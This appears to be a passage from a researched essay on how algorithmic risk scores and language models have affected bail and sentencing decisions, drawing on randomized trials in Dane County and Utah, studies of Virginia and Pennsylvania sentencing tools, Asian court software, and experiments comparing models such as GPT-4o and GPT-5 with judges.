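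### Half the hearings in Dane County

Officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a possible need for a validated risk tool in 2014 and began introducing the PSA in December 2016, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). They agreed to test it with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School instead of giving it to every judge at once.

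In the lottery that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The official at the bail hearing got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't choose a case's group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

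The lottery ran from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, and researchers then followed the cases for two years. An official called a commissioner chose between cash bail and a "signature bond," Wisconsin's name for release on recognizance. The state has no bail bond companies, so defendants given cash bail had to deposit the money with the court themselves.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results. Commissioners who saw the PSA moved modestly toward its recommendations. Here is what they did with people whose score for new arrests was 5, the same as that of Hale, the invented defendant:

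| Decision | PSA shown | PSA not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

So the printout would have made Hale less likely to be released without paying bail. Commissioners who saw the PSA did, however, set cash bail less often for people with low scores.

None of this had a measurable effect on later outcomes. Police made a new arrest in 28% of the cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

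Imai and colleagues reported that in the trial's first year, commissioners ordered release on recognizance 705 times with the PSA and 705 times without it, out of about 945 cases in each group. The PSA seems to have changed which defendants had to pay bail, but not how many, which makes the jail figure less surprising.

Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the PSA did no harm is a little generous. Defendants with a score of 5 were worse off if they had to come up with $400 when the commissioner would otherwise have released them without payment, and the county was not measurably safer.

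### Weak scores or weak bail

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect, and call both of them best guesses.

One explanation is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly as the score for missing court went up. If people with a 6 miss court about as often as people with a 3, a commissioner gains little by setting bail for the first group but not the second.

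The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would miss court or be arrested again if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail. The other 95% would do the same thing whatever the commissioner decided. This weakens one possible defense of the PSA, that high scorers were riskier but bail improved their behavior enough to flatten the rates.

If that estimate is right, hardly any tool could have changed the results. Suppose the PSA changes the commissioner's decision in 60 cases out of 1,000. At 5%, three of the 60 people would behave differently. Some of the 60 would newly have to pay and others would no longer have to, so the effects on behavior would partly cancel out. A perfect forecast would help more, but its effect would still be limited because the commissioner's decision rarely changes what people do.

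The 5% figure applies to cash bail, not detention. Most people given cash bail get out at some point, while someone in jail can't be arrested on the street. So the trial gives a county good reason to doubt that setting $500 bail for Hale protects anyone, but it doesn't show that detaining him would have no effect.

### The judge against the recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; final version in *PNAS*, 2025) used the Dane County trial to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA's recommendation followed automatically. (The paper calls the commissioner a judge.) The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

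The study counts cash bail as correct if the person would have missed court or been arrested after release on recognizance, and as a false positive otherwise. The selective labels problem is again the obstacle. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the study, that the data for evaluating a new way of deciding come from the old one.

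The lottery solves this for one comparison, between judges who see the PSA and judges who don't. Suppose it splits defendants into two groups of 1,000. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, although nobody knows that number. If judges without the PSA release 560 people who then behave well, and judges with it release 570, the judges with the PSA must have set unnecessary bail for about ten fewer people, whatever that number is.

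In the real data, seeing the PSA made no significant difference to how often the judge was right.

The comparison with the PSA alone is harder because the PSA never set bail on its own in the trial. Some evidence comes from cases where the judge and the PSA disagreed. In the group without printouts, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and the records show how they behaved. The judge also set bail for 89 people whom the PSA would have released. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible outcomes.

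Even with that uncertainty, relying on the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, without significantly reducing the opposite mistake of releasing someone who then gets into trouble. The PSA alone would also have made more mistakes overall in predicting violent arrests.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone never did better than the judge, whether they counted unnecessary bail as a hundredth as bad as a mistaken release or a hundred times as bad, though at some weights in that range neither did better. They varied the weight because a reader who cares more about crime than about unnecessary bail might prefer the PSA. For missed court dates, the judge did better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent arrests, the judge did better even if unnecessary bail was only about a third as bad.

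This is evidence against following Dane County's recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence against the PSA's scores. The recommendations came from a local decision framework, a table that converts the scores into recommendations. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases without printouts, while the judge set it in 25%. A more lenient table built on the same scores would have recommended less unnecessary bail, and might have matched the judge. A strict table does especially badly in the violence comparison because only about 5% of people had a new violent arrest. Almost everyone given bail therefore counts as a mistake, including people for whom the table recommended it because they tended to miss court.

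Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which judges should see the PSA. The best rule they found would show it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Compared with never showing it, this rule would prevent about one mistaken decision in every 100.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama3, a language model now more than two years old. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail for each defendant. It was harsher than the judge too, recommending unnecessary bail more often without significantly reducing mistaken releases. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that replacing a points formula with a language model doesn't automatically produce better advice.

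### Utah's paper files

In June 2026, some of the same researchers reported data from a second trial, in four Utah counties. A Utah judge makes the first decision about release from an online file, without a hearing and with nobody speaking for the defendant or the state (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The judge reads the charges, an officer's sworn description of the arrest, a paragraph or two long, and whatever criminal history she looks up. In the trial, a lottery determined which files also included the PSA.

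The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests and excludes people with records from other states that Utah's software couldn't read. The table compares Utah with the Dane County cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed. Each column adds up to 100% of that group's cases.

| Recommendation and decision | Dane, no PSA | Dane, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
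| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

("Release" here means release on recognizance. In the groups without the PSA, the recommendation is the one the judge would have seen.)

Utah's judges were far harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They set cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they could. Of the people the PSA recommended releasing, judges released about 20% without seeing its advice and 28% with it. Release on recognizance rose from about 18% of all cases to about 24%, too large a change to be due to chance in groups of nearly 5,000.

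In Dane County, the recommendations were stricter than the judge. The same scoring formula, used with different local tables and judges, therefore amounted to a recommendation for more bail in one state and less in the other. Whether the PSA makes courts harsher or more lenient depends on how harsh the judges and the table already were. In both places, though, judges agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often when they could see it.

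Utah's judges rejected most of the release recommendations they saw, relying on the PSA less than one might expect. The usual reason for letting judges override the tool is that they hear things its formula leaves out, but these judges decided without hearing from anyone. They did read the officer's account of the arrest, which the PSA ignores, and it may have alarmed them.

Imai and colleagues give rearrest rates for each combination of advice and decision. Weighting these by group size gives a two-year rearrest rate of roughly 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this rough calculation, Utah's judges released more people without bail and without a clear increase in new arrests, much as Pittsburgh's more compliant judges did.

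### Whether bail would help

Imai and colleagues mainly argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a defendant will do if the judge releases him without bail. The judge also needs to know what he will do if she sets bail, because a high risk is a reason to set bail only if bail would lower it. Starr made a similar point about sentencing, and the Utah researchers turn it into a method.

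They sort defendants into four types, according to what each person would do under each decision. The two groups of 100 people in this table are invented:

| Type | Would police arrest him again? | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No, whatever the judge decides | 40 | 78 |
| Preventable | Only if released without bail | 5 | 15 |
| Hopeless | Yes, whatever the judge decides | 45 | 5 |
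| Backlash | Only if the judge sets bail | 10 | 2 |

If the judge releases everyone, police arrest 50 people from Group A and 20 from Group B, so an ordinary risk tool would rate Group A as much more dangerous. But if she sets bail for everyone, the arrests in Group A go up to 55, while those in Group B fall to 7. A recommendation based on risk would set bail for exactly the wrong group. (Someone might be in the backlash type because he can't pay, loses his job while he waits in jail, and steals after he gets out.)

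A "triage score" would estimate how likely a defendant is to be each type. Nobody has built one for bail, and it would be difficult because a judge makes only one decision about each person, so nobody sees what that person would have done under the other. Imai and colleagues instead compare average results for people with similar files who got different decisions. This works only if the files contain everything that influenced the judge. That is a fair assumption in Utah, where the researchers had the same papers as the judge, including the officers' statements, which they processed with a language model. It would be much less safe if the judge had watched the defendant in court.

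The method also requires someone to put a value on each result. They must decide, for example, how bad it is to set bail for a person who would have behaved anyway, and whether a crime is worse if the judge had released the defendant without conditions. The worse the researchers rated setting bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA scored better, which makes sense because Utah's judges set less bail when they saw it. With other values, the comparison was often unclear. The researchers chose their values to illustrate the method and think the people who make the decisions should choose their own.

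The argument is stronger against money bail than against detention. Few people are "hopeless" in the researchers' sense while they are in jail, because police can't arrest them on the street. Over two years, though, most detained people get out, and the backlash type becomes more important.

A triage score would not remove the moral objections to acting on predictions either. In Group B, bail prevents 15 arrests and causes two, but 78 of the 100 people who have to pay would have avoided arrest anyway. A low-risk man could also object that he has to post bail because people like him respond to it, while a riskier man goes free because bail would not change his behavior.

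### Kentucky and Travis County

Most places introduce a tool for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare cases before and after the change. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using more than a million criminal cases in a 2018 *Minnesota Law Review* article.

Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, according to the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), a summary of Stevenson's paper. These changes wore off as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. After accounting for differing trends across the state, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

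The association told its members that these results should temper both the hopes and the fears about risk tools, but not lead courts to abandon them. That seems fair but incomplete, since releases in Kentucky rose only a little and crime rose somewhat, when supporters had hoped for many more releases with no increase in crime.

In Travis County, Texas, which introduced a risk assessment policy overnight, the effects disappeared even faster. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares people booked into jail just before the change with people booked just after it. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference in how judges treated them probably came from the policy.

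Release without a money condition rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. These are relative changes, so if 40 of every 100 defendants had been detained before, about 37 would be detained afterward. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Sloan and colleagues found no increase in violent pretrial crime, but weak evidence of an increase in nonviolent crime.

A county that measured its results after six weeks would therefore have reported success. Dane County's figures are averages over two and a half years of hearings, so they would mostly hide a similar fading if commissioners had followed the PSA closely for the first two months and then lost interest.

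Changes are larger when release doesn't depend on a judge's response to advice. Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses, without bail. It cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The program spared defendants a combined 26 days in jail for each additional missed court date. The difference in size from Stevenson's results is large, though the comparison isn't exact because these defendants faced only minor charges.

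A before-and-after study can also make the effects of other changes look like effects of the score. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched from a Virginia tool to the PSA in 2014 and changed its bail policies at the same time, and MDRC, a research organization, evaluated the changes together. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that release conditions changed most at the first hearing before a magistrate. The PSA report isn't ready by then, so the magistrates can't have been following it. Something else about the reform, such as new procedures or a new attitude toward jail, must have influenced them. Arnold Ventures backs the PSA, so it had no reason to play down the tool's part.

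### How much a null result rules out

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out small effects. The 1,891 early cases in Dane County were about 40% of the total, so the whole trial probably had around 4,700. With that many cases, the one-point difference in new arrests has a margin of error of about two and a half points. The PSA might have lowered the arrest rate by a point and a half or raised it by three and a half, but it almost certainly didn't lower it by five.

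The trial is less informative about violence. If the PSA had reduced violent arrests from 5% of defendants to 4%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect, though most people would call a one-fifth reduction a success.

The design may also have hidden part of the effect on judges. In both Utah and Dane County, the same officials decided cases with and without the PSA. After a few hundred printouts, a commissioner could learn that an open charge and two missed hearings produce a high score, and treat Hale accordingly even if his case number was odd and no score was provided. The two groups of cases would then look more alike than if half the commissioners had never seen the tool. Judges in both trials also received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trials can't separate their effects. In Kentucky, however, a change in the recommendations altered judges' decisions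 even when the scores stayed the same.

The Dane County result is strong evidence against the claim that giving judges the PSA as advice will by itself noticeably reduce crime, missed hearings and time in jail. It is much weaker evidence about places with different initial release rates. Dane County's commissioners already released about three-quarters of defendants without bail, so they had limited room to release more. Utah's judges released fewer than one in five, and the advice did increase release there.

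The trial also doesn't test a rule that judges must follow, or a tool that predicts better than the PSA did in Dane County. It suggests that a better tool would be of little use in decisions about small amounts of bail, if bail really affects only one defendant in twenty. Griffin and colleagues are checking whether the scores also predict poorly and bail also has little effect in the other places where the lab is running trials of the PSA, and they plan to combine the results.

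## What risk scores changed in sentencing

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing in 2002, fifteen years before the Dane County trial began. As in Dane County, judges took some account of the scores, but neither the number of people incarcerated nor the amount of new crime clearly fell. The sentencing results are harder to interpret than the bail results because a sentencing judge can believe a score and still have good reasons to go against it.

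### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, and it asked a new sentencing commission whether a risk tool could identify which ones to divert. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) is the main study of what followed. An earlier version (2019) describes the tool in detail.

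The commission studied a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and identified which facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It scored offenders on the type of offense, any additional offenses, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests, prior felony convictions and prior incarceration.

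Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier terms of incarceration added only nine. If a Virginia court had convicted Hale, the invented defendant, of felony theft in those years, his score would have been 13 points lower at age 30 than at 29.

The commission set the cut-off score so that about a quarter of offenders fell below it. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet and, for anyone below the cut-off, ticked a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page. For someone facing more than a year in prison, the alternative could be a shorter term in jail. Someone facing jail would get probation or another sentence in the community. The judge could find the score on a later page, but the form did not show how likely the offender was to commit another crime.

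### Longer sentences for some, shorter for others

Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders just below the cut-off with offenders just above it. The two groups should be much alike, except that only one had the box ticked. Offenders just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, though they followed it only 44% of the time.

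To estimate the tool's overall effect, the researchers compared sentences in the two years before it went statewide with those in the two years after, and subtracted any change among felony offenders whom the tool didn't cover. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

These changes roughly canceled out. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published study, which covers 64,675 cases, the share of offenders sent to jail or prison rose by one percentage point, and new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 points. Both increases could easily be chance. The margin of error for new convictions runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of 1.9, so the tool almost certainly didn't produce a large drop in crime.

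The legislature meant the tool only to spare people prison. But judges seem to have taken the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a warning, so sentences became harsher for everyone else as they became more lenient for low scorers.

A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape got sentences about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection from public anger if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime.

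One reason crime didn't fall may be that the nonviolent tool was weak. Its AUC was 0.579, near the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complicated model with many more inputs and reached only 0.591. People convicted of low-level drug and property felonies resemble one another, so they are hard for any tool to rank.

Judges also paid less attention to the scores over time. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

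### Youth raises the score and lowers the blame

Young people commit more crime than older people, so nearly every risk tool counts youth against them. Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* found that 18-year-olds scored on average twice as high as 40-year-olds on COMPAS's measure of violent reoffending risk, according to a summary in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). Seven other tools with public formulas gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history. But courts have long treated young offenders as less to blame, because they are more impulsive and more easily led.

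Virginia's judges kept to that tradition. Among offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than someone older, whether or not the box was ticked. The tool still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges departed from the score because they had better information about risk. They built a second risk score from the same court records, and judges' departures showed no relation to it. But judges were more lenient with women, young people and unemployed people, perhaps out of mercy.

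The researchers conclude that judges were pursuing a goal other than preventing crime. That is the more likely explanation, but the records can't rule out a mistake. A judge who underestimates how often 20-year-olds reoffend would give them the same sentences as one who knows the rate but thinks they deserve another chance.

### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated strict adherence. The table shows estimated percentage-point changes in the chance of going to jail or prison. The last column compares offenders under 23 with older ones.

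| Rule | All covered offenders | Under 23, relative to older offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide, as they really did | +1 (could be chance) | +4 |
| Nobody below the cut-off goes to jail or prison | −19 | +12 |
| Below the cut-off, a year in jail replaces prison, and people facing jail avoid it | −7 | +8 |

Strict adherence would therefore have achieved what the legislature wanted, with far fewer people behind bars. The benefit would have gone mostly to older offenders. By a rough calculation, the rule in the second row would have lowered the incarceration rate by about 22 percentage points for people aged 23 and over, but only about 10 for younger people.

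Those two simulations did not change the sentences of people above the cut-off. In the 2019 version, the researchers also removed judges' discretion for this group by giving each person a typical sentence for their score and guideline recommendation. The age gap then widened by 15 points, because young offenders with high scores lost the leniency that judges had shown them.

The selective labels problem kept the researchers from estimating how much crime would have followed.

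### A second Virginia study

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports much happier results from the same state. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist at Tulane, led a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. A recommendation for alternative punishment raised a low-risk offender's chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. (The university calls the tool AI, but it is a points worksheet.)

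The two studies disagree less than they seem to. All of Ho's cases had a risk score, so the data can show how much a recommendation helped the people who got one, but not how judges would have sentenced everybody without the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar benefit at the cut-off, where people just below it got sentences about 1.75 months shorter than people just above it.

Suppose that judges jailed 80 of every 100 offenders before the tool arrived, and that afterward they jail 36 of the 50 with a tick in the box and 44 of the 50 without one. Comparing the two groups shows that the tick lowers the chance of jail by 16 percentage points, but the total jailed is still 80. A state that wants to reduce its prison population needs to compare the totals from before and after the tool arrived.

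Ho's figures on reoffending are weaker evidence for the tool. When the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with 25.71% when the judge jailed the person anyway. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces recidivism. But the judges may have chosen to jail the people who looked most likely to reoffend.

Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cut-off largely avoids this problem and gives the opposite result. People just above the cut-off, whom judges jailed more often, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, partly because they spent some of that time locked up.

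### Pennsylvania's judges ignored theirs

A 2010 law required Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool, which took effect in July 2020 after years of public opposition. The tool scores people from 0 to 18 based on age, gender, prior convictions, type of offense and juvenile record. The commission received more than 100 statements, nearly all hostile, and removed the most disputed features one by one.

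The judge no longer sees a score. If the offender's risk is low or high, a box on the sentencing form contains the words "Additional Information," a suggestion that the judge order a report on the offender's background. For everyone else, the box contains "NA." A judge who sees "Additional Information" can't tell from this whether the risk is low or high.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff, for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Only two judges consulted the risk assessment tool regularly, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. Others called it "useless" or "a waste of time." One didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

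Distrust of the tool was seldom the judges' main reason for ignoring it, although researchers usually attribute this kind of resistance to professionals' distrust of algorithms or fear that algorithms will take over their work. Some of the judges did worry about racial bias or about being turned into robots. But even judges who liked other risk tools did not find this one useful.

Pruss puts most of the blame on how the state and its courts were organized. Each county had settled habits about when to order background reports, and judges saw no reason to change them. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful. The commission, trying to satisfy its critics, had taken out information that some judges would have wanted. Judges had also learned very little about the tool, because the pandemic disrupted the training. (One judge was attending an online training session in the background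 while talking to Pruss.)

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she says she has joined campaigns against such technology. But the volunteers probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues did, and the commission's own analysis also found no matching change in how often judges ordered reports. Ignoring the tool may have spared some low-risk defendants from waiting in jail for a report, which can take 60 days or more, before receiving a short sentence.

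### Both tools are still in use

Virginia has since split its tool in two, one for drug offenders and one for theft and fraud, and dropped employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed incarceration, sentence lengths or reoffending. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* covers 4,225 offenders assessed in the latest fiscal year. The tools recommended an alternative for 49% of them, and judges gave one to 49.3% of that group, or about 1,000 people.

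That rate is higher than in 2017, so judges haven't abandoned the recommendations. The comparison is imperfect because the tools are different and now recommend alternatives for about half the people they assess, though the original aim was a quarter. An "alternative" can also still mean incarceration, since about a third of the people who got one went to jail instead of prison.

Pennsylvania's tool is still in effect, at least officially. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still contained the 2010 requirement in 2026, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page lists the 2020 version as the one in effect. The commission has also published a new validation study, according to its *Reports and Publications*. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, in a text current to November 2024, courts "shall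 use" the tool.

### Departing from the score can be right

When a bail judge releases a high-scoring man because she expects him to return to court, she is making a forecast that he can prove wrong. A sentencing judge, however, may accept the tool's forecast and still depart from its recommendation. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same fraud, and the younger man is twice as likely to commit another felony. The judge gives both men probation because she thinks the younger one is less to blame. Even if he reoffends and the score proves right, that doesn't show that he deserved prison.

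A court that graded its judges by how often they followed the tool would count her decision as a failure. But not every departure from the tool is as justified as hers. Virginia's judges also gave longer sentences to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score, and differences in what the defendants deserved can't explain that gap.

Other departures have little to do with the judge's opinion of the offender. About 90% of the Virginia felony cases in the commission's report ended in guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the risk result while they negotiate, so the sentence may reflect a deal that the judge merely approved. A strong majority of the judges surveyed for *Judging Risk* also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison.

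Official statistics can hide all of this. Virginia's commission reports that judges agreed with the guidelines for 88% of the offenders it assessed for risk. But when the assessment recommends an alternative to the ordinary prison term, the guidelines allow either sentence, so the commission counts the judge as agreeing whichever she chooses. She has to give written reasons only for a sentence outside the guidelines, so she can send a low-risk offender to prison without explaining why.

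The drop-down menu that *Judging Risk* proposed would at least record the judge's reason. If she thought the score was too low, the commission could check that prediction against what such offenders do later, but it couldn't check a belief that the crime deserved prison that way.

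## Tools that propose the sentence itself, including language models

Virginia's tool showed judges which offenders might avoid prison but didn't recommend sentence lengths. Other tools propose a specific sentence, such as ten months in jail. Since no later event can show that ten months was right, developers usually rely on judges' past decisions.

### Learning from past sentences

Suppose a court has sentenced 100 people for possessing a small amount of a drug. Half got six months and half got twelve, depending mostly on the judge. A tool that learns from these cases would propose about nine months for everyone. If every judge followed it, similar defendants would get similar sentences, which is what critics of inconsistent sentencing want. But that wouldn't show that nine months is better than six months or probation.

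Averaging can also erase justified differences. Perhaps the people who got twelve months had also been selling the drug to teenagers, and the database doesn't record it. Once judges follow the proposals, their sentences become data for the next version of the tool. Agreement between judges and the tool would then rise every year, partly because the judges were copying it.

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of general text, and it can read a whole case file, propose a sentence and give reasons for it. If a court convicted Hale, the invented defendant, of theft, the model could take account of a letter from his employer, which a points formula can't do. But nobody can trace the length of the sentence it proposes back to a particular set of earlier cases.

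### Malaysia, China and Taiwan

In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a tool that recommends sentences based on past ones. The judiciary developed it with a company called Sarawak Information Systems and built it into the courts' electronic case system, according to the University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice*. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the tool at first covered only drug possession and rape, and was meant to bring parity to sentencing. Chee's *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* (2020) explained that the recommendations drew on court records from 2014 to 2019 and that the magistrate could reject them.

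The defendant could see the proposed sentence before the magistrate decided, and could then withdraw a guilty plea. David Wong, the chief judge of the two states, presented this as a benefit of the new process, according to SAYS's *A Malaysian court just sentenced 2 drug accused using artificial intelligence*. Defendants do benefit, since they often plead guilty without knowing what sentence they will get. But because they see the proposal first, it can affect a case even if the magistrate later ignores it.

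Hamid Ismail defended a man sentenced with the tool's help. He called its use unconstitutional and objected that Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code doesn't provide for AI in the courts (Chandran, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*). Wong had expected a challenge, and told reporters that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until someone tested it in court (SoyaCincau, 2020). Ismail appealed, but he said many lawyers wouldn't, which could leave their clients with overly harsh sentences.

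Courts in Kuala Lumpur started using the tool in mid-2021 for 20 types of crime. MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that the Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and that criminal lawyers had been given no chance to comment. The complaint is serious because the tool's only standard is past practice, so a defense lawyer who wants to argue that a client's case differs from earlier ones has to know which facts the tool used to compare them.

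Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and helps judges choose a sentence. In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court encouraged such tools but said that AI must never decide in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. The same opinion supports software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual outcome. Such a warning can put more pressure on a judge than advice does. If the superiors who decide on her promotion see it, she may have to defend an unusual sentence to them.

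Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, introduced an AI sentencing information system in 2023. Software reads past judgments and labels the facts that bear on the sentence. A user then selects the facts of a new case and sees the sentences courts gave in similar cases. The public can also use the system, so a defense lawyer can look up the same information as the judge. This partly addresses the Malaysian Bar Council's complaint.

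### Language models against federal judges

A language model is easier to compare with judges than a risk tool is, because researchers can give the model and the judges the same file. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first released in January 2025) used a language model to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a war crimes appeal. The legal question was whether a general who supplied an army was guilty of aiding its crimes if he hadn't specifically directed his help toward them. The original researchers gave some judges an earlier decision that supported the conviction and gave others one that went against it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal.

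The defendant's remorse had no bearing on the legal question, but it seems to have affected the judges. When the earlier decision supported conviction, they upheld the conviction every time if he was unrepentant but only 40% of the time if he was remorseful. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, upheld it 96% and 100% of the time, respectively. Only about eight judges decided each version of the case, while the model decided each one 25 times. Law students had behaved much like the model.

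Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was competent but a worse judge than the professionals, since otherwise one would have to believe that students are also better judges than the professionals. That inference seems hasty, because students could be worse at most of a judge's job and still be better at ignoring remorse when it is legally irrelevant.

At sentencing, though, remorse is usually relevant. When the researchers told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work and then dismissed it because his crimes were so grave. That is a reasonable way to decide guilt, but a judge choosing his sentence would be expected to give the same facts some weight. The researchers never asked GPT-4o for a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have given them any.

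Results from newer models were more mixed. Four of the eight setups that could read the full file were affected by how sympathetic the defendant was, and one of those four was harsher on the remorseful defendant. GPT-4.1 followed the earlier decision at one randomness setting but tended to do the opposite of what that decision supported at another, and a court that bought such a system would probably not know about the setting.

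A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had already decided. A passenger was badly injured in a car accident, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. One state capped her damages at $250,000, and the other would let her collect all $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

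The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%, so some of them may have been trying to get an injured woman full compensation. One of the two legal tests was also so vague that Posner and Saran doubt it had a single correct answer.

Both experiments offered a choice between two outcomes, and the law favored one of them. A burglary statute that allows any sentence from one to ten years gives a model much less guidance. The perfect score is good evidence that a current model would keep its proposal within the legal range and notice a mandatory minimum, but we can infer very little from it about whether the model would choose well between two years and four.

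Writing a full judgment is harder still. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on 74 tasks at the level of a magistrate's work. The best model averaged just under 7 points out of 10. Across all the models, the average score for drafting criminal judgments was 4.4, lower than for answering discursive legal questions.

### Facts that shouldn't matter

Researchers often change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the proposed sentence changes, rather than asking whether the sentence is right.

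Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 models on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed details such as the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked for a new sentence each time. On average, such a change altered the proposed sentence in more than 15% of cases. Larger and newer models were not clearly fairer. Models whose proposals came closer to the real sentences tended to show more bias, as one would expect if they had learned the judges' biases too. Human judges never sentenced the altered cases, so the study can't show whether judges would have been more consistent than the models.

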